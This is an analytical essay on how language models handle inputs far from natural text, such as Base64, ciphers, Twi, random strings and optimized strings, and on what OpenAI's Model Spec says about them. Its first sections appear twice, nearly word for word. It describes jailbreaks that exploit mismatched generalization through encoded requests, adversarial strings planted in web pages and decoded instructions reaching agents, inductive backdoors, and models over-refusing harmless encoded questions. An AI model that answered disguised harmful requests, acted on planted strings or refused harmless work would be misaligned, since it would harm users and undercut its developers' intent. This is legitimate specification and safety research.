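# Specifying intended model behavior on inputs far from natural human text

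## What makes an input far from human text, and when do models receive one?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do software agents that write code, search the web and operate other programs. Developers teach the models how to behave (when to help, when to refuse, how to answer someone in distress) almost entirely with natural text, the kind of text people write for other people to read. But the models also accept ciphers, corrupted files, sentences in languages with few written records, and runs of random symbols, and they produce some output for each. A specification states what developers intend a model to do with such inputs, which may differ from what it actually does.

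### Tokens and training

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common English word is usually one token, while a rare word breaks into several. Modern tokenizers also keep single characters or bytes in the vocabulary as a fallback, so they can convert practically any text. How finely a text breaks up depends on the text the tokenizer's builders used to create the vocabulary. *The African Language Tax* (2026) compares about a dozen tokenizers and finds that Twi, a major language of Ghana, takes about 1.5 to 2.1 times as many tokens as English. Amharic, which has its own script, takes between 2.5 and 9.7 times as many.

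A language model processes each token as a number, and the arithmetic is the same whatever order the numbers come in. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different strings of twenty tokens. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) point out in *Unnatural language processing* that a language model can assign a probability to any of them. The model has no equivalent of the syntax error with which a compiler rejects a malformed program.

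In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. They then teach it how to behave using alignment data, such as example answers to imitate or judgments about which of two replies is better. Pretraining data are larger and more varied than safety training data, and Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argue in *Jailbroken* that this leaves a model with many abilities that its safety training never covered. They call the resulting failures mismatched generalization, which occurs on inputs that the model can handle but its safety training doesn't extend to.

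### Three meanings of "far"

"Far from human text" may mean that the model assigns the input a low probability, that the alignment data contain nothing like it, or that people cannot read it.

Researchers usually measure improbability with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For a string of N tokens t₁ … t_N:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

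Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If "The kettle is boiling" is split into four tokens and a model gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.001, 0.2 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are 3.00, 6.91, 1.61 and 2.30. Their average is 3.45, so the perplexity is about 32, the same as for a choice among 32 equally likely tokens at every step.

If the tokens are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000, a model that has learned nothing gives each one a probability of 1/100,000, so its perplexity is exactly 100,000. A trained model has a higher perplexity on the same string, because training has moved its probability onto tokens that make sense in context, and randomly drawn tokens mostly don't. If at each step it spreads 99% of its probability evenly over 1,000 plausible tokens and 1% over the other 99,000, the average negative log probability rises from 11.5 to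 about 16.0 and the perplexity to roughly 9 million. So 100,000 works as a floor on perplexity for long random strings, though a short one can fall below it by chance.

Kervadec and colleagues worked with two small models from the OPT family, which has a vocabulary of 50,265 entries. Prompts found by an automated search had average perplexities of about 41,000 and 30,000 on the two models. Prompts written by people for the same tasks averaged 600 and 400, far above the kettle sentence, although any English speaker could read them. Text with low perplexity can also be unnatural. One word repeated a thousand times becomes very predictable after the first few repetitions, but nobody writes like that. Perplexity depends on the model as well as the string, and no single value marks where human text stops.

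It is harder to check whether an input is absent from the alignment data, because developers seldom publish those data. Readability has an obvious test, but the result depends on the reader.

Base64 and Twi show how much the three can differ. Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data with 64 ordinary characters. Email attachments, small images inside web pages and security certificates are often encoded this way. In Base64, "Good morning" becomes "R29vZCBtb3JuaW5n", which hardly anyone can read at sight. Web crawls pick up plenty of Base64, though, and Wei and colleagues think it likely that large models learned it in pretraining while their safety training included nothing so unnatural. They inferred this from how the models behaved in 2023 rather than from training data, but the inference is plausible.

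A greeting in Twi is ordinary human text, but it may still be far from nearly everything a model has seen. Twi has more than 10 million speakers, according to *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026). Yet *AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports only 10.6 million tokens of Twi in FineWeb2, a large multilingual collection of web text, or about one token per speaker. Swahili has about a hundred times as much, which is still far less than English. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) puts all African languages together at less than 0.5% of a web-scale corpus.

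### Is "out of distribution" well defined?

Researchers would often call all of these inputs out of distribution, meaning unlike the inputs a model was trained on. They disagree about whether the phrase has a clear sense for language models.

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs as blurry for models trained on web-scale data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) also treats true out-of-distribution data as hard to define for such models, and its experiments begin with a smaller, clearer case. The researchers considered a character-level model trained only on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typing errors. Misspelled stories are almost certainly out of distribution for that model, and the researchers could set the size of the shift by choosing what share of the words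 to misspell. Researchers don't have this control over a model trained on much of the web, because its training data already includes typos.

Other papers use the term "out of distribution" without difficulty because they tie it to a task. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to summarize news articles that receives a cooking recipe. Recipes are ordinary text, and pretraining surely covered thousands of them, but a recipe is out of distribution for the model's summarization training.

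Most disagreement about whether an input is out of distribution goes away once a writer specifies which training data they mean. Base64, for example, can be inside the distribution of the pretraining data but outside that of the alignment data. The writer still needs a measure of how much an input differs from that data, since most long sentences never appeared in training word for word and models handle them without trouble. Automatic detectors do not supply that measure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a detector built on a supervised model can only pick up atypical internal representations or uncertain predictions, and that neither is the same as being outside the training distribution.

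The other difficulty is that more than the text can shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts goals and the interaction protocol as part of the distribution for language models. On that view, a model can receive plain English in a situation unlike any in its alignment data.

### Sorting the inputs

To decide what a model should do with an input, it helps to ask whether the input carries a message and whether the model can recover it. A message here is something a sender meant that could be restated in plain language.

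| Kind of input | Harmless example | Is there a message? | Can the model recover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded text: a message rewritten by a reversible rule | "Hppe npsojoh" ("Good morning", each letter moved one place) | Yes | Depends on the rule and the model |
| Low-resource language: a human language with little text in the training data | "Maakye" ("Good morning" in Twi) | Yes | Often in part |
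| Random string: tokens drawn by chance | "Vol}; lantern ührung seventy" | No | Nothing to recover |
| Optimized string: found by automated search for its effect on a model | "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" | Usually none | Nothing to recover, yet the string has an effect |

The optimized string fits worst. It comes from Kervadec and colleagues, who found that adding it after the name of a lake or an island gets one of the OPT models to name the right continent more reliably than adding "belongs to the continent of". Nobody wrote the string to communicate anything, but it affects the model much as a question would, and it contains "Antarctica", a readable word on a relevant subject.

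A well-encrypted file contains a message, but to a model without the key it looks the same as a random string. Whether a message exists depends on the sender, and the model has only what it can recover from the input. It therefore cannot reliably follow an instruction that begins "if the input has no message", but it can at least act on one that begins "if you can find no message".

How much of the original meaning a reader can recover also varies. A program that opens a file with the wrong character encoding may turn "café" into "cafÃ©", and the reader loses little. But enough of this damage in a contract or a dosage table could make a crucial number wrong even when the subject is still clear.

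### Where such inputs come from

A good deal of what models take in today was never typed by a person at a keyboard.

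## What makes an input far from human text, and when do models receive one?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do software agents that write code, search the web and operate other programs. Developers teach the models how to behave (when to help, when to refuse, how to answer someone in distress) almost entirely with natural text, meaning the kind of text people write for other people to read. But the models also accept ciphers, corrupted files, sentences in languages with few written records and runs of random symbols, and they produce some output for each. How a model should respond to such inputs is a matter of specification, which means stating what its developers intend it to do, as distinct from what it actually does.

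### Tokens and training

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common English word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. Modern vocabularies also include single characters or bytes as a fallback, so practically any text can be converted. The number of tokens a text needs depends on its language. *The African Language Tax* (2026) compares eleven tokenizers and finds that Twi, a major language of Ghana, takes about 1.5 to 2.1 times as many tokens as English, and that Amharic, which has its own script, takes 2.5 to 9.7 times as many.

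A language model receives each token as a number and applies the same operations whatever order the numbers come in. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different strings of twenty tokens. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) point out in *Unnatural language processing* that a language model can assign a probability to any of them. It has no equivalent of the syntax error with which a compiler rejects a malformed program.

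In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. They then teach it how to behave using alignment data, such as sample answers to imitate or judgments about which of two replies is better. Pretraining data are larger and more varied than safety training data, and Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argue in *Jailbroken* (2023) that this leaves a model with many abilities that its safety training did not cover. They use the term mismatched generalization for cases where a model's abilities extend to a kind of input but its safety training does not.

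### Three meanings of "far"

Someone who calls an input far from human text may mean that the model gives it a low probability, that the alignment data contain nothing like it, or that people cannot read it.

Researchers usually measure improbability with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For a string of N tokens t₁ … t_N:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

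Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If "The kettle is boiling" is split into four tokens and a model gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.001, 0.2 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are 3.00, 6.91, 1.61 and 2.30. Their average is 3.45, and the perplexity is about 32. A model that chose among 32 equally likely tokens at every step would get about the same score.

If tokens are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000, a model that had learned nothing would give each a probability of 1/100,000, and its perplexity would be exactly 100,000. A trained model has a higher perplexity on the same string because it puts most of its probability on tokens that make sense in context, and random draws are mostly other tokens. If at each step it spreads 99% of its probability evenly over 1,000 plausible tokens and 1% over the other 99,000, the average negative log probability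 rises from 11.5 to about 16.0 and the perplexity to roughly 9 million. So 100,000 works as a floor for the perplexity of long random strings, though a short one can fall below it by chance.

Kervadec and colleagues measured perplexity on two small models from the OPT family, whose vocabulary has 50,265 entries. Prompts that an automated search found averaged about 41,000 and 30,000 on the two models. Prompts that people had written for the same tasks averaged 600 and 400, far above the kettle sentence, although any English speaker could read them. Unnatural text can also have low perplexity. One word repeated a thousand times becomes very predictable after the first few repetitions, but nobody writes like that. Perplexity depends on the model as well as the string, and no single value marks where human text stops.

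It is harder to check whether an input is absent from the alignment data, because developers seldom publish those data. Readability has an obvious test, but the result depends on the reader.

Base64 and Twi show that an input can be far from human text in one sense but not in another. Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data with 64 ordinary characters, and email attachments, small images inside web pages and security certificates often use it. "Good morning" becomes "R29vZCBtb3JuaW5n", which hardly anyone can read at sight. But a crawl of the web picks up plenty of Base64, and Wei and colleagues think it likely that large models learned it in pretraining while their safety training included nothing so unnatural. They infer this from how models behaved in 2023 rather than from the training data itself, but the inference is plausible.

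By contrast, a greeting in Twi is ordinary human text but may be far from nearly everything in a model's training data. Twi has more than 10 million speakers, according to *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026). Yet *AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts only 10.6 million tokens of Twi, about one per speaker, in FineWeb2, a large multilingual collection of web text. Swahili has about a hundred times as many, but that is still little compared with English. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) puts all African languages together at less than 0.5% of a large web corpus.

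### Is "out of distribution" well defined?

Much of the technical literature would call all these inputs "out of distribution", meaning unlike a model's training data. Researchers disagree about whether the term has a clear meaning for language models.

The breadth of pretraining data makes it hard to tell which inputs fall outside the training distribution. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary as blurry for models trained on web-scale data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) also treats true out-of-distribution data as hard to define for such models, and its experiments begin with a clearer case. The researchers used a character-level model trained only on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typing errors. Misspelled stories are almost certainly out of distribution for that model, and the researchers could set the size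 of the shift by choosing what share of the words to misspell. They could not control the shift this way for a model trained on much of the web, because its training data already include typos.

Others use the term "out of distribution" without difficulty because they tie it to a task. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to summarize news articles that receives a cooking recipe. Recipes are ordinary text, and pretraining surely covered thousands of them, but they are out of distribution for the model's summarization training.

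Most of the disagreement goes away once writers specify which training data they mean. Base64, for example, can be inside the pretraining distribution but outside the alignment distribution. Writers still need a way to measure how unlike that data an input is, since most long sentences never appeared in training word for word, yet models handle them without trouble. Automatic detectors do not provide such a measure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a detector built on a supervised model can only pick up atypical internal representations or uncertain predictions, and that neither is the same as being outside the training distribution.

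For language models, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts goals and the interaction protocol, as well as strings, as parts of the distribution that can shift. On that view, a model can receive plain English in a situation that has no counterpart in its alignment data.

### Sorting the inputs

When deciding what a model should do with an input, it helps to ask whether the input carries a message and whether the model can recover it. A message here is something a sender meant that could be restated in plain language.

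| Kind of input | Harmless example | Is there a message? | Can the model recover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded text: a message rewritten by a reversible rule | "Hppe npsojoh" ("Good morning", each letter moved one place) | Yes | Depends on the rule and the model |
| Low-resource language: a human language with little text in the training data | "Maakye" ("Good morning" in Twi) | Yes | Depends on the language and the model, and often only in part |
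| Random string: tokens drawn by chance | "Vol}; lantern ührung seventy" | No | Nothing to recover |
| Optimized string: found by automated search for its effect on a model | "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" | Usually none | Nothing to recover, yet the string has an effect |

The optimized string fits worst. Kervadec and colleagues found that placing it after the name of a geographic feature gets one of the OPT models to name the right continent more reliably than the phrase "belongs to the continent of" does. Nobody wrote the string to communicate anything, but it still affects the model much as a question would, and it contains a readable word on a relevant subject, "Antarctica".

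A well-encrypted file contains a message, but without the key it looks the same as a random string. A model cannot tell from such an input whether the sender included a message, so it cannot reliably follow an instruction that begins "if the input has no message." It can at least act on "if you can find no message," because that condition depends only on what the model can recover.

How much meaning a reader can recover from damaged text also varies. A program that opens a file with the wrong character setting turns "café" into "cafÃ©", but a reader can still recognize the word. Enough of this damage in a dosage table could make the crucial number wrong even though the subject is still clear.

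### Where such inputs come from

People type only a small part of an AI agent's input, perhaps one sentence setting the task. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent works. The model processes everything accumulated so far and produces a call to a tool, such as a file read or a web search. The surrounding software then runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input.

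Mason (2026), in *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, analyzed 857 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between November 2025 and March 2026. Tool results made up 79.4% of the conversation by bytes, the model's own text 12.7% and the user's text 7.9%. All the sessions came from one heavy user, so the exact split may not hold elsewhere. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, found a similar pattern in about 4,300 sessions they collected from 43 developers, themselves included. Sessions averaged 73.6 model calls that followed a tool result and 8.9 that followed a user's message. A few very long sessions raise these averages; the medians are 15 and 1.

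Both studies cover coding agents, and the share in ordinary chat is probably much lower. Some tool output is also natural text. In Mason's sessions, three quarters of it came from reading files, and people presumably wrote many of those for other people. Logs, identifiers, compiled data and blocks of Base64 are less like human text, and they can accumulate. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) warns that verbose tool results, if left alone, crowd out the user's request and the system's instructions within a few iterations. In one set of tests by Yuan and colleagues, a model with its reasoning mode switched off made 2,757 attempts to edit files, of which 95.4% failed, and its longest run lasted 786 turns. Each error message may be readable, but hundreds of them in a row don't resemble anything people write to one another.

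Agents also write to other agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied logs that open-source developers chose to share, and found that in 48% of Claude Code sessions the agent gave at least one task to a subagent, a separate agent it starts for that task. A model then writes the subagent's instructions and receives its report.

Speakers of minority languages can produce such inputs without special tools. For example, a Twi speaker might type a question that seems ordinary to them.

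Someone generally has to search for an optimized string. Kervadec and colleagues used strings of five tokens, and even at that length the OPT vocabulary allows about 3 × 10^23 combinations. Finding a string with a chosen effect in an input is therefore some evidence that somebody put it there on purpose, whereas finding a garbled log or a greeting in Twi is not.

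## What do published specifications say about unreadable input?

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version that OpenAI (2025) released on October 27, 2025 covers topics as varied as bomb-making and tone in voice calls, but it has no example in which a user sends Base64, a random string or a corrupted file. Several general clauses still apply to such inputs. One rule mentions ciphers and foreign languages, but it applies only to what the model writes.

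OpenAI has since revised the Spec, most recently on October 29, 2026, so individual clauses may have changed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the latest version with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them "philosophically and practically similar", so the main principles have probably survived.

### Messages and tokens

Under the Spec, a valid input is a conversation, which is a list of messages that each have a role and some content. The role identifies the source: OpenAI, the developer who built an application on the model, the user, a tool such as a web browser, or the model, which OpenAI calls "the assistant". The content can be any sequence of text or other data. Validity therefore depends only on the outer form, so a user message made of forty random symbols is valid.

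OpenAI's Model Spec hardly mentions tokens, which OpenAI describes as "just an idiosyncratic unit for measuring the length" of inputs and outputs. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that the company tries to keep implementation details such as internal token formats out of the Spec, because those can change while the intended behavior stays the same. OpenAI also writes the Spec mainly for people to read and debate. That is reasonable for a public document, but it means that OpenAI was thinking about messages people might plausibly send, which most possible token strings do not resemble.

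### When the assistant can't tell what the user wants

The clauses on unclear intent are the most useful for unreadable input. OpenAI notes that a message may contain no instruction, as when a user pastes an error message and hopes for an explanation. The assistant should try to work out what the user wants. If the intent is still unclear, it should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. An agent should lean toward caution and minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

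The word "expected" makes this last rule depend on both how likely a misreading is and how much permanent damage it would do. OpenAI gives no numbers. As an example, suppose an agent is 90% sure that a garbled note asks it to archive a folder. It can go ahead, since anyone can restore an archive. If the note seems to ask it to permanently delete the folder, 90% is probably too low.

OpenAI also wants the assistant to assume that users have goals similar to those of "an average, reasonable human being", and not to bother them with trivial questions. This works well for vague requests but helps less with random strings, which such people rarely send. The sender may have pasted the wrong thing or may be testing the system, and the assumption doesn't help the assistant judge which is more likely.

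The closest examples to unreadable text involve cameras. In one, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. In the compliant reply, the assistant says it can't quite make out the label and asks for the name of the medication. OpenAI marks two other replies as violations: a flat "I can't answer that", and a guess that the pill looks like ibuprofen. In another example, a user with a blurry video feed asks for a nearby Italian restaurant, and the assistant should answer without mentioning the blur. Together these examples come close to a policy for damaged input. If the request depends on the damaged part, the assistant should mention the damage and ask for a better copy, not guess. Applying this to text is an inference, but a small one.

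OpenAI also ranks possible answers when the assistant is unsure of its own abilities. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. One pair of examples involves MD5, a function that turns any text into a string of 32 characters. The assistant may recall the MD5 result for "hello", which appears in many programming tutorials, but for "gremlin" it should recommend a tool. A model that partly knows a cipher faces the same choice, and by this ranking a fluent but wrong decoding is worse than admitting that it can't read the message.

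### Whose instructions count

The Spec ranks instructions by source in what OpenAI calls the chain of command. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then system, developer and user messages, and then guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override. Tool outputs and any files, images or quoted text inside a message have no authority, so the assistant must treat instructions in them as information. Users can delegate authority to this material, sometimes implicitly. For example, someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the instructions in the project's README file.

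OpenAI's Model Spec requires the assistant to collect possible instructions from the Spec and from "unquoted plain text" in system, developer and user messages. Whether this includes encoded text depends on what "plain text" means. To a programmer, it is any string of characters without formatting, which includes Base64. In cryptography, plaintext is a message before encryption, which would exclude encoded text. The programmer's sense is more likely, because OpenAI contrasts the phrase with quotations, images and tool outputs. Even then, it is unclear whether the user's authority extends to a sentence that the assistant obtains only by decoding what the user typed.

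### Disguised content and other languages

OpenAI's October 2025 Spec mentions encodings in only one rule, in the section on disallowed content, such as instructions for making weapons. If the assistant provides such content "written backwards, enciphered, in another language" or otherwise disguised, OpenAI treats this as providing it directly. The Spec has no general same-meaning rule, which would do something similar for inputs by having a model treat a message as it would treat the same message in plain language.

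The rule on outputs applies indirectly to encoded requests. If the answer to a harmful request is disallowed, it stays disallowed when the request arrives in cipher. A model can also make the opposite mistake, over-refusal, by turning down a harmless question because it came in Base64. The rule on disguised content doesn't address this, but under a more general rule, the assistant should never refuse a request unless the chain of command requires it.

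OpenAI makes an exception for transforming material that users supply. The assistant may translate, summarize or encode most such material even if it could not have written it from scratch, because users already have the content and many other tools can do the same job. But it must not add new disallowed details or infer missing parts. If a text is damaged, the assistant can therefore restore illegible words in an old family letter, but not in a set of weapon instructions.

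The Spec has little on languages other than English. In one example, a user asks in Korean whether all lives matter, and the right reply is a plain yes in Korean. In the English example before it, the user has mentioned living in the United States, and the assistant adds a note about the phrase's political history. OpenAI intends the same question to get different answers in different contexts, and the language of a message can be part of the context. Any rule that messages with the same meaning should get the same answer would have to allow for this.

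### Applying the Spec to five inputs

Suppose a user sends only the question "What is the capital of Ghana?" in Base64. The user most likely wants an answer, perhaps as a test. If the assistant can decode the message, replying "Accra" and mentioning the decoding would count as a safe guess with a stated assumption, and refusing would break the rule against unnecessary refusals. The Spec doesn't settle whether the user wanted the answer or only the decoded sentence, or whether the reply should also be in Base64, but a wrong guess would matter little for a question like this.

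The stakes are higher if the decoded text tells an agent to delete last month's reports. Since it's unclear whether a decoded sentence has the user's authority, the best guide is OpenAI's clause on instructions of uncertain origin. Its example is a user who pastes text without reading it carefully. OpenAI wants the assistant to ask that user before taking any action that could have bad consequences. A user who pastes Base64 may well not know what it says either.

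Suppose a parent asks in Twi how to bring down a child's fever. The question is ordinary unquoted text in a user's message, so it has the user's full authority, and the rules on medical information apply as they would in English. Under the clause on uncertainty, a model that only partly understands Twi should express doubt when doing so would or should affect what the user does, especially when the stakes are high. It should therefore tell the parent how it understood the question. OpenAI doesn't specify how sure of its reading a model must be before it gives advice, or whether it should switch to English, which the parent may not read. The clause also works only if the model can tell that its Twi is poor.

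If someone types "Vol}; lantern ührung seventy" into a chat window, the assistant should say that it can't find a message and ask what the user meant. A lighthearted reply would fit, since OpenAI wants the assistant to respond with good humor when people test a microphone, and this may be the typed equivalent.

Asking for clarification doesn't work when no one is there to reply. Suppose a developer uses a model to label thousands of customer comments as positive or negative, and one comment is a random string. When software will read the output, OpenAI wants the assistant to produce exactly what the developer asked for, in the requested format, even if the request is somewhat ambiguous. But either label would be made up, and the Spec ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one. The assistant would have to consider what the developer would want, and the Spec gives no example of such a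 case.

The Spec gives the most guidance on corrupted bytes from a tool. Suppose an agent has to reorder stock for a shop, and the file of stock counts comes back unreadable. Tool output has no authority, so anything in it that looks like a command is only data. OpenAI wants the agent to look for missing information in context or other trusted sources before asking the user. If it finds no good copy, it should report the damage and ask for one, as with the pill bottle, rather than spend the user's money on orders based on a guess.

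Light damage is harder to handle. If a missing digit turns 170 into 70, the file may look fine, and the Spec doesn't specify how much checking is enough. It also doesn't describe what an agent should do when failed tool calls come to make up most of its input. OpenAI does require a time limit on every agent's task. When the limit is reached, the agent must stop until someone renews its permission, which at least ends a long run of failures.

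An optimized string is the hardest of the five. "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" only prompts a small model to name continents, but suppose a string with a stronger effect turns up on a web page that an agent is reading. The page has no authority, and OpenAI also tells the assistant not to let such content influence how it interprets higher-ranking principles. The agent is therefore fairly clearly meant to do what it would have done without the string.

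It is much less clear how a model could comply. The clause's examples are commands, moral appeals, logical arguments and attempts to confuse the assistant into playing a different persona, all of which a model can recognize and decline to go along with. An optimized string may contain no instruction that the model could decline, and it may already have had its effect by the time the model has processed it. The case is even less clear if the string is in the user's own message, where unquoted text does have authority. The user may be a researcher who wants to see the effect, or may have copied the string without knowing what it does.

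### From the document to the model

Even a clear clause doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In the March post, OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Spec. Training can lag behind a new version, and it can accidentally teach the wrong thing. It also can't cover every behavior, because real use includes many rare cases that appear only at scale. Finally, a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in situations unlike its training.

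The last two reasons are the most relevant to unreadable input. One possible result is mismatched generalization, in which a model that had learned to refuse in response to certain English words could pass every test in English and still answer a Base64 version of a request it would refuse in English. OpenAI mentions a partial remedy called deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written policies before answering.

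The same post argues that a public target helps people tell whether a behavior is "a bug or a feature". This is also a good reason to cover strange inputs. If a model responded to a random string with a poem, users might find it odd but would struggle to point to a clause the model had clearly broken.

OpenAI also tests how well its models follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that test 225 specific clauses. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the Spec and a short scoring guide, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. Among the six models tested, compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking itself. The newest, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 87%.

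These figures are weak evidence about unreadable input. Guo and Wolfe describe the prompts as everyday, simple scenarios rather than adversarial or trick prompts, and mention none that are encoded or garbled. At least one researcher checked each prompt for realism, and a random string might well fail that check. The clause on disguised content may have a prompt that involves a cipher. But Guo and Wolfe wrote every prompt to test a clause, so they are unlikely to have tested an input that no clause covers. They plan to add tool use, longer conversations and adversarial settings.

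### Rules and judgment

OpenAI's update of August 18, 2026 did little to fill these gaps, judging by the summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. It clarified how the assistant should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and it removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning. The summary mentions no changes on encodings or languages. The update also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which, judging by its title, could include advice for a model that can't decode a message.

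The October rewrite put more weight on judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should understand human intentions and values well enough to use good judgment where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how earlier conversation, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want. This could help with unreadable input. For example, a garbled line after ten messages about French verbs is probably a badly typed French sentence. The model has much less evidence if the garbled line is the whole conversation.

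Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If so, they also give the model little basis for judging inputs unlike any example.

When Anthropic announced a new constitution for its models in January 2026, it had already chosen judgment over rules for most situations. It argued that models must apply broad principles, rather than mechanically follow specific rules, to act well in novel situations. It acknowledged that rules make models more predictable and easier to test, but worried that rigid rules can go wrong in unanticipated situations. It kept a few absolute prohibitions for especially high-stakes behavior.

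That concern applies to unreadable input, since nobody can write a rule for every strange string. But a model also learns its judgment from training, mostly on natural text, and that judgment may not carry over to a cipher any better than a rule would. Judgment is also harder to check, because two careful people could read the same principles and disagree about whether an agent should have stopped at a corrupted file or worked around it. In its March post, OpenAI defends explicit policies partly because they reduce variation across similar prompts and make the behavior easier to understand, even when a model could work out the right behavior for itself.

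## What should a model do when no one has said what it should do?

Training data do not fill the gaps in a written specification, because many behaviors match the alignment data but differ on inputs the data do not cover. Suppose there were ten possible inputs, the data covered eight of them, and a model could either answer or refuse each one. Four behaviors would fit the data equally well, because the model could answer or refuse each of the two remaining inputs. In general, m^(N−n) behaviors fit the data, where N is the number of possible inputs, n is the number covered, and m is the number of possible responses to each, and for a language model N is vastly larger than n.

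This is called underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several hypotheses and doesn't show which is right. A trained model still responds to every input in some specific way, influenced by its architecture, starting weights and training examples. But these factors explain only what the model does. If a model responds to random strings with poems, it doesn't follow that anyone wanted poems, even if every similar model does the same.

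### How models fill the gap

*Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (2024) examines a simple case where the training data fit both a counting rule and a hierarchical rule. To illustrate with brackets, a counting rule accepts any string with as many opening brackets as closing ones, while a hierarchical rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. Both rules accept "(())", but only the counting rule accepts "))((". LSTMs, an older type of neural network, consistently learned the hierarchical rule. Transformers, the type used in today's language models, learned different rules depending on their settings and their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training.

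Earlier studies reviewed in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that models differing only in their random seed reached nearly equal accuracy but generalized differently out of distribution. A developer who tested two such models on familiar inputs might have no reason to prefer one over the other.

Models can often guess what people mean, though. *Task ambiguity in humans and language models* (2023) gave people and models tasks with more than one reasonable interpretation. The largest models trained with human feedback matched or beat the human participants but fell short of an ideal reasoner. This is encouraging for encoded text and low-resource languages, where the sender meant something, but it is less help with a random string, which has no intended reading.

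Xu, Westover and colleagues tested how models fill such gaps and reported the results in *How do LLMs generalize when we do training that is intuitively compatible...*, a post on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum. They chose pairs of behaviors that agree on all the training prompts but differ on the evaluation prompts. In one pair, every prompt has a tag that names a language, and a model can either answer in that language or always answer in English. The tag always names English during training, so both behaviors fit. Before training, the model answered Spanish-tagged prompts in Spanish. After training on another model's answers to the English-tagged prompts, it answered Spanish-tagged prompts in English.

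The model, usually a large one from Alibaba's Qwen family, still worked after the training. The researchers counted a change only if the model kept more than 90% of its original score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They later added similar conditions for harder reasoning problems and for following instructions.

More varied training data helped in some cases. A model trained with English, French and German tags also followed a Spanish tag, but one trained with English, British English and Scottish English tags still answered the Spanish tag in some kind of English. Adding unrelated instruction-following examples made little difference, even when they were 90% of the mix.

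Other results are harder to explain. When Xu and colleagues swapped the languages and trained the model on Spanish tags, it still followed an English tag. A model trained on requests to mention elephants still mentioned cats when asked to. But a model trained on requests to mention plants kept mentioning plants when the researchers asked for animals.

The researchers offer a toy explanation from linear regression, in which a model computes its output as a·x + b·f, where x is the main input and f is a flag. If f is always 0 in training, b has no effect on the training error, and a penalty on large weights pushes b to zero. The trained model therefore ignores the flag when it changes to 1. But this doesn't explain why the ability to follow the flag disappears while other unused abilities survive. The researchers' best guess is that no short general theory exists.

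These experiments used readable prompts, and the researchers did not choose their settings at random, so the results don't show how often training spreads in this way. But since swapping elephants for plants can change the result, a developer probably can't predict a model's behavior on Base64 by looking at its training examples.

Training can also affect behavior too broadly or too narrowly. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* reports that training on a very narrow set of examples can change a model's behavior far beyond them. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* describes the opposite problem, in which a model may learn to behave as intended only when it sees a surface pattern that was consistent in its training data, such as the same system prompt. Well-formed sentences could be such a pattern, since alignment data contain little else. *Learning the Wrong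 Lessons* (2025) provides some evidence for this. It found that models link topics to particular sentence structures and that these links affected whether GPT-4o and a smaller open model refused requests.

### When familiar concepts come apart

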